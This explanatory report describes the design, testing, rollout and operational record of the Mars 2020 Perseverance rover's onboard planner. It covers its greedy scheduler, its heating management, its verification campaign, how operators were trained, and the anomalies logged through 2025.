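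*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Curiosity had enough spare energy and idle time for about 200 more hours of work over the three campaigns, or roughly three hours per sol. An onboard planner could recover only some of this time. The largest loss came from waiting for decisions from Earth, and 41% of Curiosity's sols were "restricted" because data arrived too late. The team also lacked the time to prepare enough activities for plans that covered several sols. Because the three campaigns consisted mainly of driving and remote observation, the results may not apply to drilling.

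The designers of OBP also wanted to reduce work on the ground. Curiosity's planners scheduled the rover's naps and heating themselves, and preparing the sequences could take more than nine hours. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) gives five hours as the aim for Perseverance.

### What the plan file contains

Operators send Perseverance a plan file instead of the master sequence. The file can hold up to 100 activities, each of which starts a command sequence that people have written. The onboard planner (OBP) can change when an activity runs, but it does not write the commands.

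An activity can have more than one window in which it may start. If it is still running at its cutoff time, the rover stops it and runs a cleanup sequence. Operators can mark activities that must not run at the same time, for example to keep the robotic arm still during a drive.

Operators also set a minimum battery charge for the entire plan and another for the handover to the next plan. They can limit how much data the rover collects before the handover.

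In the design that Rabideau and Benowitz describe, each activity is either mandatory or optional. Operators must ensure that the mandatory activities fit under normal conditions. Optional activities have lower priority, and the onboard planner may schedule one only if it leaves enough energy and data capacity for the next plan. Mandatory activities are exempt from this restriction. The designers also wanted operators to be able to request a drive that continues until time or energy runs out, or to offer several versions of an activity so that the planner could pick a less demanding one if necessary.

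When operators make one activity depend on another, they can require that the earlier one has succeeded, or only that it has finished, successfully or not. A third, looser option requires that the earlier activity has either finished or dropped out of the schedule. This keeps the activities in order without letting one dropped activity block all the later ones. If a dependency refers to an activity that the onboard planner cannot find in the current plan or the previous two, the planner treats the condition as unmet. A wrong reference can therefore prevent an activity from running, but it won't cause the rover to run one too soon.

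Cutoff times let operators protect an important activity from a less important one. In Chien's example, a drive follows a set of images and must start by a certain time. Under the old system, planners reserved extra time for the images and fixed the start of the drive. With OBP, they give the images a cutoff that leaves time for cleanup before the drive's latest start. The images can then run long if there is time to spare, but they cannot prevent the drive.

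### How the scheduler fills the day

OBP consists of two programs, a scheduler that makes the timetable and a plan controller that carries it out. The scheduler works through the activities in order of priority, in steps that Gaines set out in his 2022 talk:

1. It reads the rover's current state, then marks the communication windows and the activities it has already committed to.
2. It takes the activity with the highest priority and finds the start times that satisfy its window, its dependencies and the limits on data and simultaneous use of equipment.
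3. If the activity needs warm hardware, the scheduler adds heating before and during the activity.
4. It rules out start times that would leave the battery too low, and adds a period of wakefulness if the rover would otherwise be asleep.
5. It adjusts the heating where activities can share it, and places the activity at one of the remaining times. If there are none, it leaves the activity out.
6. It moves on to the activity with the next highest priority and repeats steps 2 to 5.

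The scheduler checks the limits by keeping a forecast of each resource over the whole schedule. The battery forecast, for example, falls while the rover is awake and rises while it sleeps. In the 2017 prototype, the scheduler tested start times by temporarily adding the activity and looking for violations, then chose the earliest time that caused none.

Heating makes scheduling harder. Motors and instruments take longer to warm up on a cold morning, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. To limit the number of cases, the scheduler divides the day into short intervals and assumes the temperature is constant in each. Parjan and Gaines give intervals of 10 minutes, and Gaines gives 15 as an example. Two activities that use the same hardware can share heating if they run close together, which saves energy but means the scheduler cannot treat them separately. In a later talk,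 *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, Gaines (2025) calls heating by far the most complicated part of OBP.

Operators also take precautions with the onboard planner. Chien describes one for activities that need heating but have less than 15 minutes of leeway in their start time. The planning tool on the ground adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and warms the hardware sooner. This uses some extra energy.

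The scheduler is "greedy", meaning that it schedules activities one at a time and does not move one it has already placed. CASPER, by contrast, could move or delete activities to repair a plan. Rabideau and Benowitz show how a greedy method can miss a good schedule. Suppose two activities cannot run together, and the more important one can start at any time but the other must start immediately. The scheduler gives the first slot to the more important activity and drops the other, although both would have fitted in the reverse order.

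The number of activities affects how long scheduling takes, so the scheduler considers only some of them at once. The rest wait in a "hopper", and the scheduler adds them as earlier activities finish. The first group must include all the mandatory activities, because otherwise the scheduler could give optional activities the energy that mandatory ones would need later.

The scheduler can take tens of seconds to make a schedule, and any new activity set to start during that time would be late. It therefore places nothing new in a short "commit window". Once an activity's start time falls within this window, the scheduler commits to the activity and passes it to the plan controller.

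OBP makes its first schedule when a plan begins and a new one each time the rover wakes up. It also makes a new schedule if an activity fails, is aborted, or ends much earlier or later than planned. While the rover is awake, a timer triggers a new schedule every hour. Each time, OBP can reschedule all the activities it has not yet committed to, so an activity that did not fit in the morning may fit in the afternoon.

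### What the plan controller can change

The plan controller runs about once a second and handles smaller deviations without waiting for a new schedule. It can start a later activity early if the rover is idle and the activity is ready, and it can delay an activity that isn't ready at its scheduled time. For example, if a motor is colder than predicted, the controller extends the heating and delays the activity until the motor is warm enough.

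If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the scheduler looks for another slot. The rover drops the activity only if no suitable slot remains in the windows operators allowed. The controller also uses measured temperatures to decide when to start heating, so on a warm day the rover can heat its hardware for less time than operators predicted.

JPL separated the scheduler from the controller because they need different priorities on the rover's processor. Users expect an activity to start within a couple of seconds of its scheduled time, so the controller needs a fairly high priority. If the slower scheduler had the same priority, it would hold up other important software.

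### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rover begins its plan at 10:00 with its battery at 80%. It loses 12 percentage points for each hour awake and gains 6 for each hour asleep. The next plan starts at 16:00, and the operators want at least 60% left for it. Only one activity can run at a time, and the example ignores heating and scheduling time.

| Priority | Activity | Duration | Condition | First schedule, at 10:00 | Revised schedule, at 10:40 |
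|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph a rock | 60 min | None | 10:00–11:00 | Finished at 10:40 |
| 2 | Drive | 90 min | Rock images have finished | 11:00–12:30 | 10:40–12:10 |
| 3 | Photograph the new surroundings | 30 min | Drive has succeeded | 12:30–13:00 | 12:10–12:40 |
| 4 | Survey the sky (optional) | 20 min | At least 60% charge at 16:00 | Left out | 12:40–13:00 |
| – | Sleep | – | – | 13:00–16:00 | 13:00–16:00 |

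At 10:00 the scheduler places the first three activities, which keep the rover awake for three hours. The charge at 16:00 would then be 80 − (3 × 12) + (3 × 6) = 62%. Adding the sky survey would keep the rover awake for 20 minutes longer and reduce that charge to 80 − 40 + 16 = 56%, which is below the limit, so the scheduler leaves the survey out.

The rock images finish 20 minutes early, at 10:40. The plan controller can start the drive immediately because the drive was waiting only for the images. The early finish also triggers a new schedule. Without the survey, the rover could now go to sleep at 12:40 and would have 68% battery charge at 16:00. The survey would reduce this to 62%, which is within the limit, so the scheduler adds it.

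If the drive motors had needed heating until 11:00, the drive could not have started before then. If the drive had failed, the rover would not have taken the pictures of its new surroundings, because they required a successful drive. If the operators had required only that the drive end, successfully or not, the rover would have taken those pictures wherever it stopped.

### Why JPL chose a simple algorithm

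Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and about 90 programs share it. An optimal scheduler would have to compare many possible schedules, and even ten activities can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. OBP tries only the order set by the activities' priorities. Even so, Rabideau and Benowitz calculated that their prototype's running time would, in the worst case, grow with the cube of the number of activities, so twice as many activities could take eight times as long.

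The designers also had to choose the scheduler's priority, which determined how readily other programs could interrupt it. A low priority would have made it slow to respond to changes, while a medium priority meant it could delay the software that finds a safe path as the rover drives. They chose medium because the plan controller could handle most small deviations and the scheduler would not need to run often. In OBP's first year of regular use, producing a schedule took six seconds on average, according to Gaines's 2025 talk. Deep Space 1's planner, which could undo its choices, took 50 to 90 minutes per plan, but it ran on a slower processor and solved a different problem.

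JPL kept the requirements loose so that a greedy method could meet them. OBP had to take activities in order of priority and break no constraints. It did not have to find the best schedule, fit in as many activities as possible or even place every mandatory one. Testers can check the priority order and constraints directly, but they would have to solve the scheduling problem themselves to tell whether a schedule was the best possible.

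The simple design saved computing time, but Rabideau and Benowitz also wanted it to improve productivity "in a manner that is relatively predictable to the operators". The team debated whether OBP should work out which activities had to come first because others depended on them, but left this to the ground because the software's order might have conflicted with the one operators intended. Operators therefore have to rank each activity below any it depends on, or OBP may never schedule it.

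Two later decisions also favored simplicity. An early version of the scheduler used a numerical search in its heating calculations. The developers replaced it with a table, which takes a fixed time to consult, and could then show that the scheduler would always finish. They also tested a commit window whose length changed with the expected scheduling time. It made rescheduling more effective, but they judged that the gain did not justify the extra code and testing, so the rover uses a fixed-length window.

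The rover loses some opportunities as a result. Gaines said in February 2022 that a ground tool would compensate by finding the best order for scheduling the activities. Two months later, Gaines, Chien and colleagues described a tool that simulated many possible versions of a day and could use the results to set priorities. It was still a prototype, and the mission had not decided which tools to use. These accounts do not show how many activities the greedy method loses in practice.

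Nor do the simple rules make each day easy to predict, since durations and temperatures still vary.

### What operators approve and what they no longer see

Soon after Perseverance landed in February 2021, the team began using software on the ground to schedule the rover's naps and heating. People could check the schedule before sending it to the rover. With the onboard planner (OBP), they can still predict a schedule, but the rover may change it after the uplink without their approval.

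| | What operators approve | What the rover decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The list of activities and the command sequence for each | Which optional ones run, and which activities drop out because they no longer fit |
| Timing | Start windows, expected durations and cutoffs | The actual start times |
| Order | Priorities, dependencies and activities that must not overlap | The order of activities, where these rules leave it open |
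| Heating | Which hardware each activity needs warm, and tables of predicted heating times | When heating starts and how long it lasts |
| Sleep | Battery limits | When the rover sleeps and wakes |
| Communication | The communication windows | Nothing; OBP must work around them |

How much the rover can decide depends on how tightly operators constrain its activities in the plan file. For the first release, the team planned to add constraints that kept most activities in their original order. The onboard planner would then mainly close the gaps between activities and let the rover sleep earlier.

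JPL also restricted how OBP could act on its decisions. OBP's requests for the rover to sleep or wake up go through the same software as commands from the ground, and that software checks that the rover will not sleep through a communication window. The rover's existing fault protection still monitors power, temperature and battery charge, and JPL added monitors for errors in the plan and the battery estimate.

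In the example above, operators would have approved the sky survey as an option, but the forecast they saw would have left it out. They would not have learned until the data came down that the rover had rescheduled the drive and carried out the survey.

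## Perseverance: tests and trial runs before the handover

JPL began developing Perseverance's planning system in 2016. One goal, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), was to start using the system within 90 days of landing. The rover landed in February 2021. In February 2022, Gaines expected its onboard planner (OBP) to be ready that fall, but it did not enter regular use until October 5, 2023.

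The delay helped the testers. They started in October 2021 and did most of the work on the first release in spring 2022, when they could draw on more than a year of real drives, observations and temperatures from the mission.

### Showing that the scheduler always finishes

A scheduler that ran for too long could leave the rover with an outdated schedule or slow down other programs. The developers therefore calculated how many steps it might need in the worst case. In the formula that Reich and Chien (2025) give in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, the largest term simplifies to

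(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³

where n is the number of activities. Reich and Chien define p as the total number of preheats, but the formula makes more sense if p is the number per activity. On that reading, giving every activity one preheat raises the multiplier of n³ from 136 to 1,032, almost eightfold.

Most of the scheduler's computation goes into checking the battery forecast. To place an activity, the scheduler tries it at each point where the forecast changes, and it checks the forecast again each time. Both the number of trials and the length of each check grow with the number of activities, n. The number of steps is therefore proportional to n² for placing one activity and n³ for placing all of them.

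To show that the scheduler always finishes, the developers checked that each part of its algorithm had a limited number of steps. The scheduler considers each activity only once and compares a limited number of start times with a limited number of forecast points. The only part without a limit was the numerical search in the early heating calculation, which repeated until its answer was close enough and might never have stopped. A table replaced this search, so the whole algorithm then had a limit.

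This argument is about the algorithm, so the code could still contain a mistake. Even a scheduler that always finishes may finish too late. The developers estimated that a schedule would take less than 30 seconds, with 60 as the upper limit, and added a throttle to stop the scheduler from running too often.

The argument also does not cover communication between programs, where Deep Space 1's (DS1's) software failed in 1999. OBP's scheduler and plan controller also run separately and exchange messages. A model checker can search for faults in such exchanges, but accounts differ on whether JPL used one for OBP. Parjan and Gaines list model checking among the methods used by Perseverance's software developers. Chien's *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022) mentions only static analyzers, which look for errors in code without running it. Chien explains that more ambitious formal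 methods require rare expertise and handle quantities such as time and energy poorly.

JPL also reviewed the code by hand and tested it, but testing cannot prove that software is free of bugs. According to Chien, even the highly verified software of NASA's space shuttle had 0.1 remaining defects per 1,000 lines, and leading software companies have about 0.2. Gaines puts OBP at 45,000 lines, so at those rates it would still have contained about five to nine defects after testing.

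### Testing one ability at a time

The teams behind Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) and the small satellite IPEX mostly tested their planner by running whole scenarios. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance, because the rover's activities and the conditions on Mars vary more than a satellite's. OBP also reschedules so often that one plan can be carried out in a huge number of ways. The Perseverance team therefore concentrated on testing individual abilities, such as managing the battery, waking the rover and handing over from one plan to the next.

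The testers wrote 154 requirements for the first release and grouped their tests into 32 "verification activities". They kept a table of which tests covered each requirement, and often used several tests for one requirement. Test engineers discussed each set of tests with the software's developers, tried the cases in a quick simulator and then ran them formally. They searched the results for anything they could not explain and presented them at a review before counting a test as evidence.

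The team used four testbeds:

| Testbed | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | OBP's code | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All of the rover's flight software | Most of the recorded tests, at six to eight times real speed |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computers | Speed, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, imaging and other real activities |

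Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Some led to a software fix, after which the testers repeated the scenario that had gone wrong. For others, the team settled for a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Parjan and Gaines do not say how many anomalies led to new rules, which leave the fault in place and give operators one more thing to check. Reich and Chien later reported slightly different totals for the campaign: 35 verification activities with 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items passed, and 59 problem reports.

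The testers also took plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600, converted them into plan files and ran them in simulation with OBP in control. These plans combined activities in ways that tests of single abilities did not. For sols 385 to 410, when the rover was covering ground quickly, the team compared how far it would have driven under OBP and under the old system.

Because JPL had these real plans, it dropped its formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have run the software many times under randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say these tests would have been critical if the rover had used OBP from landing. The real plans were a better guide to ordinary days than invented ones, but they covered only conditions Perseverance had already faced. Random tests might have produced a rare combination of conditions that it had not.

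The developers had postponed the "hopper", which holds waiting activities, to the second release. Integration tests of the whole system then showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected, so the team moved the hopper into the first release and had to test it as well.

### Following one failure through a schedule

One verification activity checked whether OBP obeyed the dependencies between activities. Parjan and Gaines describe a test with five activities, which copied the way the driving team planned to structure its work:

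| Activity | Condition for starting | Result after A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Ended in failure |
| B | None | Unaffected |
| C | A has succeeded and B has finished | Dropped |
| D | C has finished or is not scheduled | Could still run |
| E | D has finished or is not scheduled | Could still run |

OBP's first schedule contained all five. While A was running, the test engineer sent a command that made it fail. C could run only if A succeeded, so OBP had to remove C even if B finished normally. It did so in a later schedule and kept D and E.

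The test covered two opposite errors. If OBP had kept C, the rover might have attempted an activity without the result it depended on. If OBP had dropped D and E as well, one failure would have cancelled the rest of the chain.

In a related test, the first activity ran so long that the second no longer fitted before its cutoff. OBP also dropped the third activity if operators had set the stricter condition that the second must have finished, but ran it if they had also accepted "not scheduled". Both results were correct, so the software tests could not show whether operators would choose the condition they wanted.

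### Why heating was the hardest part

Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating. The heating an activity needs depends on when it starts, and the energy that heating uses can rule out that start time. If OBP revises the schedule when some heaters are already on, it has to work out which heating is still useful.

The rover can also heat some hardware while its main computer is off, but a separate unit then has to control the heaters and return control when the computer wakes up. At some times of day, a device is too cold for its heater to warm it enough. At other times, it needs no heating, and turning the heater on anyway could push the rover over its power limit. If a preheat stops early, how far the heat has spread through the hardware is uncertain.

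The testers fed false temperatures to the simulated sensors and changed the heating tables to provoke particular responses. They moved some of these tests from workstations to a testbed with flight computers and more realistic connections to the heating system. But temperatures on that testbed were still simulated, and the twin rover, being on Earth, did not cool as it would on Mars.

Some hardware did not suit flexible scheduling. Waldram gives the example of the small arm that handles rock samples. Switching its heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which could damage it or trigger fault protection. Operators therefore had to keep the rover awake across several activities, although OBP would normally let it sleep when possible. SHERLOC, an instrument on the main arm, has a narrow range of acceptable temperatures, so its heating could vary only slightly.

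### From the twin rover to Mars

In July 2022 the team ran its first large end-to-end test, on the twin rover. Over three days, staff planned a set of observations with the mission's tools, checked the plan file in simulation, ran it on the rover and examined the data. The software tests had mostly used files written by test engineers. Because staff made the plan themselves this time, the test could show whether the plan file matched what they intended and whether they could understand the results. It included few kinds of activity and little advance planning.

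A second test, in November, covered more of the operations cycle. The staff planned several sols ahead, then prepared the detailed plan, which included a drive on which the rover chose its own path. This was the first drive by any rover with OBP in control. The staff then used the results in another planning session, which could show whether the next shift could work from a schedule that had changed on board.

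The next three trials took place on Perseverance itself between May and July 2023:

| Trial | What OBP controlled | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 30 minutes, including early and late starts, stopping an overlong activity and switching off the plan | Dummies that moved no mechanisms |
| 2 | Communication windows, sleep, waking, and heating with the rover awake or asleep | Dummies |
| 3 | A whole sol | Real science and engineering work |

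All three trials of OBP on Mars succeeded. The first tested whether OBP worked with the software and computer there, when a mistake could do little harm. The second added real heaters in the Martian cold, which no testbed could reproduce. In the third, unlike in the first two, activities took as long and used as much energy as they would in normal work.

Waldram explains that the trials served mainly to confirm that testbed results applied to the real rover. Three successful trials were too few to show how often OBP would fail. According to Chien, OBP had run more than 400 plans by December 2025, which is much stronger evidence. The trials also did not reproduce the daily pressure of operations, because engineers had prepared the plans well in advance and then inserted them into the usual process.

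The mission held an operational readiness test of its daily work from August 2 to 14, 2023. Staff used their normal facilities, procedures and deadlines, but the twin rover stood in for Perseverance. They planned one simulated sol, ran it on the twin and used the data to plan the next. Because they were also operating the real rover, they had to run the test on their days off from planning. Waldram notes that JPL's Mars missions had rarely, if ever, attempted such a test during operations.

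The team fully met 18 of the test's 19 objectives. Waldram marks the other, which concerned heating that continues from one plan into the next, as partly met but doesn't explain why. Twelve of the 19 concerned tools, procedures and training, such as having people practice their new roles or learn a common vocabulary. The result is therefore better evidence that the staff could run the process than that OBP would be reliable.

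### Preparing the staff and persuading the scientists

A working group of flight and ground software developers and operations staff first met in 2017 and, after two breaks, met continuously from April 2022. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, credit the group with settling which features operators needed and which changes they would not accept.

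From February to May 2023, the planner team met the instrument teams every week to work through how each team's work would change and to check that the rover would still take the observations scientists intended. Between April and September, staff also held tabletop exercises, in which they planned sols without running the flight software. This way, they could find unclear responsibilities with little effort. In an exercise on September 7, after the readiness test, staff were still identifying changes to the procedures for collecting rock samples.

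More than 150 people attended a "flight school" in July. Its seven sessions totaled over ten hours and covered planning, anomalies and analysis of the returned data. The mission also created a temporary expert role, the OBP Chair, for both planning and data analysis. The chairs explained why OBP had scheduled activities as it did, checked the new files, and produced a record of what the rover had done. After about six months, other engineers took over these duties.

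According to Waldram, the team made these points to the scientists:

- OBP could adjust the times of activities, but scientists still controlled when each was allowed to run.
- Scientists still decided what each activity contained.
- The new system would not make the science worse, and might sometimes improve it.
- The energy savings justified the effort, and would matter more as the rover's generator weakened.

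The plan file supported the first two points, although the onboard planner (OBP) could still drop an activity that scientists had allowed to run. The claim about science quality was a prediction, because the tests could show that OBP followed the scientists' constraints but not that people would always write the right ones.

The planner team was so anxious to keep its promises that it made the ground software too strict at first. When the software combined the time windows of several requests, it allowed only times that suited all of them. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the science and instrument teams were willing to accept a looser method that should work 99% of the time.

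Operators also had to adjust their expectations. OBP usually starts an activity as early as it can, while an experienced planner might expect the rover to choose a start time that saves energy. Hazelrig and colleagues say the training taught people to expect the earliest possible start in nine cases out of ten.

Practice also helped. The mission's ground scheduler used the same algorithms as OBP, so operators had already seen much of its behavior. On August 25, 2023, the mission also adopted planning with constraints, which gave operators about six weeks of daily practice before the rover began making its own schedules from what they wrote.

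### Deciding that OBP was ready

The working group listed everything the mission normally did with the rover and looked for anything that would not work under the new system. It wanted operators to be able to do every activity without an unreasonable burden. If even one activity had still needed the old method, the mission would have had to maintain two sets of tools and procedures indefinitely. Waldram lists a higher risk of commanding errors among the consequences.

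The group did not require every feature in OBP's code to work, and the mission team never switched on some of them, such as expanding activities and groups of alternatives. The team judged that the benefits of these features would not justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them. Leaving them off also reduced the number of behaviors that the tests had to cover.

JPL also scaled back its plans for the daily check. It had intended to simulate many possible versions of each day and guard against the bad ones before approving the plan, but decided to simulate only the most likely version and deal with real problems as they arose. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is usually enough, because the constraints in a plan leave few ways for the day to unfold and the rover still has fault protection. The change made daily planning practical, but it meant that operators would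 not preview most of the schedules the rover might choose.

Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge that the new system's unresolved risk was highest when it entered service. Operators had used the old method for decades, including two and a half years on Perseverance. That method remained available, and on August 10 the staff had practiced switching from it to OBP and back.

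## Perseverance since October 2023: rollout, record and fallbacks

Perseverance's onboard planner (OBP) has scheduled the rover's days since October 5, 2023, apart from a few periods when operators went back to the old master/sub-master method. The mission gave the planner more freedom in two stages, SP1 and SP2.

### SP1: same order, flexible times

In SP1, the rover could change when activities ran but not their order. Waldram compares an SP1 plan to an accordion. When an activity took more or less time than expected, the ones after it moved to fit.

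The ground tools imposed these limits by automatically adding constraints to every early plan, as Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*. Some constraints kept the activities in order and reduced how often they overlapped, and others limited how far an activity could move. The constraints were temporary and took extra development work, but Connell and colleagues consider the work worthwhile because the constraints built trust and let engineers test the planner's features in phases.

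Rock sampling was an early test of that trust. Hazelrig and colleagues recall being told that the mission would never use OBP for sampling because sampling was too complex and risky. Operators tried it about a week after the rollout, and the first two attempts failed. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that position sensors tripped fault protection on sols 942 and 947.

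Under the old method, the rover would have stayed awake and kept heating hardware for steps that could no longer happen. OBP dropped those steps, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The third attempt succeeded in a weekend plan that began on sol 949, and the rover still had enough energy to drive more than 300 meters the next day. Verma and colleagues estimate that without OBP, the team would have needed a sol to recharge and three more weekday planning cycles to reach the same point.

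Waldram says the team came to trust the system once operators were used to writing constraints, developers had checked how the ground tools encoded them, and the rover was saving time and energy. Lifting SP1's restrictions then became the team's top priority for Simple Planner, apart from critical bug fixes and changes to procedures. The restrictions kept the rover and its operators from using much of what the software could do. Waldram mentions no minimum number of successful plans required first, so the decision seems to have rested on experience and judgment.

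### SP2: reordering, longer drives and optional activities

SP2 allowed the rover to reorder activities within the operators' constraints, extend drives and add optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the last of the capabilities operators wanted became available in May 2024. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover began using a new version of its flight software on May 16. They do not discuss the planner, but the dates suggest a connection.

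Operators usually want a drive to go as far as possible, but they can't let the predicted battery charge fall below 40%, which limits how long a drive they can schedule. The rover usually has more charge than predicted, so operators can allow a longer drive and include commands that stop it if the charge falls too low.

The mission left several of OBP's features off and does not plan to use them:

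| Feature | What the rover could have done with it |
|---|---|
| Expanding activities | Continue an activity until time or energy ran out |
| Switch groups | Choose between several versions of an activity |
| Preferred times | Aim for a start time that operators preferred over the earliest one |
| Complex dependencies | Follow conditions that combine several "ands" and "ors" |
| Pausing for relay passes | Interrupt an activity while communicating with an orbiter |
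| Data-volume optimization | Use limits on data to shape the schedule |

The team judged that none of the unused features was worth the extra testing and preparation. Hazelrig and colleagues had ranked OBP's features by how much time, energy and science they would gain, with control of sleep first and control of heating second. Most of the unused features appear in that ranking, all below optional activities, which came seventh.

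Operators could also get some of the benefit of an expanding drive by setting a generous time limit and a battery cutoff. Connell and colleagues add that adding capabilities does not always improve software, because operators have to keep them all in mind while working to a deadline.

### The record to December 2025

The developers have published totals for three dates:

| | January 29, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | December 2025 |
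|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | More than 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | More than 700 |
| Onboard scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | Not given |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | More than 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | More than 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

By September 2025, OBP had made 10,688 schedules for 384 plan files that people approved, or about 28 per file. The average plan covered 1.7 sols, so OBP made about 16 schedules per sol. Chien gave the same daily average in the abstract of an October 2026 talk.

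Many of these schedules were probably almost identical to the ones before them, since OBP reschedules even when everything has gone as planned. The totals include only activities that the rover carried out, not those that OBP dropped, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

OBP was in control in July 2024 when Perseverance drilled the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which contains potential signs of ancient microbial life. Chien lists the find among discoveries made under OBP. The mission could therefore do its most important work with the planner running, but people had chosen the rock, and the rover might well have collected the same sample under the old method.

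### Longer drives and fewer lost days

OBP allows most self-navigated drives to start earlier, and operators can often let them end a little later. Verma and colleagues estimate that these changes add tens of meters to an average drive, and up to 75 meters to some. They estimate a total gain of nearly 800 meters between October 2023 and September 2024, when difficult terrain often kept the rover from navigating by itself.

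Operators have also found new ways to use the flexibility. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the next morning's sun would warm its drive motors and the next drive could start sooner. Fixed heating times would not have allowed the earlier start.

The planner also handles slow heating better. Between sols 142 and 777, activities failed eight times under the old method because hardware had not reached its target temperature by the time heating was due to end. On sol 1250, near the coldest part of the year, the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than expected from models or past experience. The rover waited, then completed both the arm activity and a later drive. Verma and colleagues say this avoided two planning cycles of recovery work.

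Optional activities let the rover use spare time and energy on the same sol. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319 in November 2024, in which the rover completed 96% of the optional activities. These added about 7.7% to the number of activities operators had directly requested. Many were observations of the atmosphere, which scientists like to repeat at the same time each day. In one case the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

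A 96% completion rate also suggests that operators could have asked the rover to do more. If forecasts of time and energy had been accurate, the rover would presumably have had to skip more of the optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground tools do not count these activities against the predicted energy budget. Operators can therefore mark an activity as optional to get around a forecast they know is too cautious.

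Chien sees more value in the rover reaching its main objectives in fewer sols, because it less often has to spend a sol recharging. He also argues that OBP can improve measurements by the SHERLOC instrument. The old method often heated SHERLOC beyond its ideal temperature. On a warm day, OBP can start heating later and take the measurement sooner. But this works only if operators allow the observation time to shift, and SHERLOC's narrow temperature range limits how much they can allow.

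Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports the most recent overall figure, from a paper that found a gain of more than 10% in the rover's science productivity. The meaning of that gain depends on what the researchers counted, since an extra weather observation and an extra rock core both count as activities but differ greatly in value.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people who built the system or work with them at JPL. Waldram helped to test OBP and later led Simple Planner. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) credit the planner with reducing wasted time and energy, but Chien and Gaines helped to develop it and Francis handled the project's work with scientists. Verma and colleagues, who operate the rover's arm, drill and wheels, are the most open about the system's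 shortfalls, though one of them was also an engineer on Simple Planner. They concede that it is nearly impossible to work out what the rover would have done under the old method. Any estimate of the planner's overall benefit is therefore uncertain, whoever makes it.

### Surplus energy and a missed planning goal

In its first year, OBP saved about 10% of the energy that the rover's nuclear generator produced, by reducing heating and time awake. That was more than 20% of the energy left over after essential needs such as communication and survival heating.

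The rover could not use about half of the energy it saved, because its battery was often nearly full. When it is, OBP keeps the computer on to use up the excess. Verma and colleagues calculate that the rover disposed of more than twice as much energy this way as it used for all its driving in the same period.

Ground forecasts of battery charge were still too pessimistic. They treated power use as steady when it fluctuated, and they did not allow for how often activities finished early. Operators regularly approved plans in which the battery was forecast to reach its lower limit. The lowest actual charge all year was more than 12 percentage points above that limit, enough for almost two more hours of driving, or over 200 meters. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90% full, and only one ended below 80%.

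OBP had made the schedule less cautious, but operators still used cautious forecasts to decide how much to put in the plan file. Hazelrig and colleagues said in March 2025 that the mission was using three models of the rover's power and had not yet reconciled them. Waldram suggests reconciling the models, adding more optional activities and letting the battery run lower.

Verma and colleagues want drives to continue until the measured charge reaches the limit, and think the rover could then cover much more than a kilometer in a weekend. In the first year, operators tried the kind of long weekend drive the designers had in mind only once, on sol 1003. The rover could have driven nearly 800 meters over two sols, but a fault stopped it before it began navigating by itself.

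The mission also missed its goal of preparing each plan in five hours. Waldram gives an average of 6.5 hours by January 2025, a figure that probably includes plans for several sols, which take longer. Hazelrig and colleagues report that single-sol plans took under six hours and that planning had become an hour shorter since the rollout. Perseverance's process is faster than Curiosity's, which took 16 hours over two shifts just after landing and about seven hours by 2020, but not all of the difference is due to the planner. People still choose the targets and write the command sequences, and the mission had designed its whole ground system for a shorter planning day.

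### The 25 anomalies

The mission filed 159 formal anomaly reports between October 2023 and early 2025. Waldram links 25 of them, or about 16%, to Simple Planner. The count is broad because Simple Planner includes almost everything new in daily operations. Far more of the reports concerned problems staff caught on the ground, including in simulation, than problems on the rover.

Only six of the 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram's breakdown by cause also adds up to six, and the halves suggest that one case had two causes:

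| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OBP's flight software | 1.5 | OBP failed to schedule one activity, partly because of the software. In another case, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, by relay through an orbiter, and a software flaw led the rover to reject the plan file. |
| Thermal data | 3.5 | The heating information that the ground supplied to OBP contained errors. |
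| Ground tools | 1 | There was a problem in the process for using a tool. |

The remaining 19 reports include cases where OBP scheduled an activity at an unexpected time, discrepancies between power models, and mistakes in how the ground tools encoded which activities could overlap.

Heating caused the most failures, as the team might have expected from the tests before the rollout. OBP needs different thermal data than the old method did, and engineers prepare it with new scripts. The scripts are imperfect, so people have to check the results by hand, and they sometimes miss an error. Faulty models and inputs had also caused many of Earth Observing-1's anomalies.

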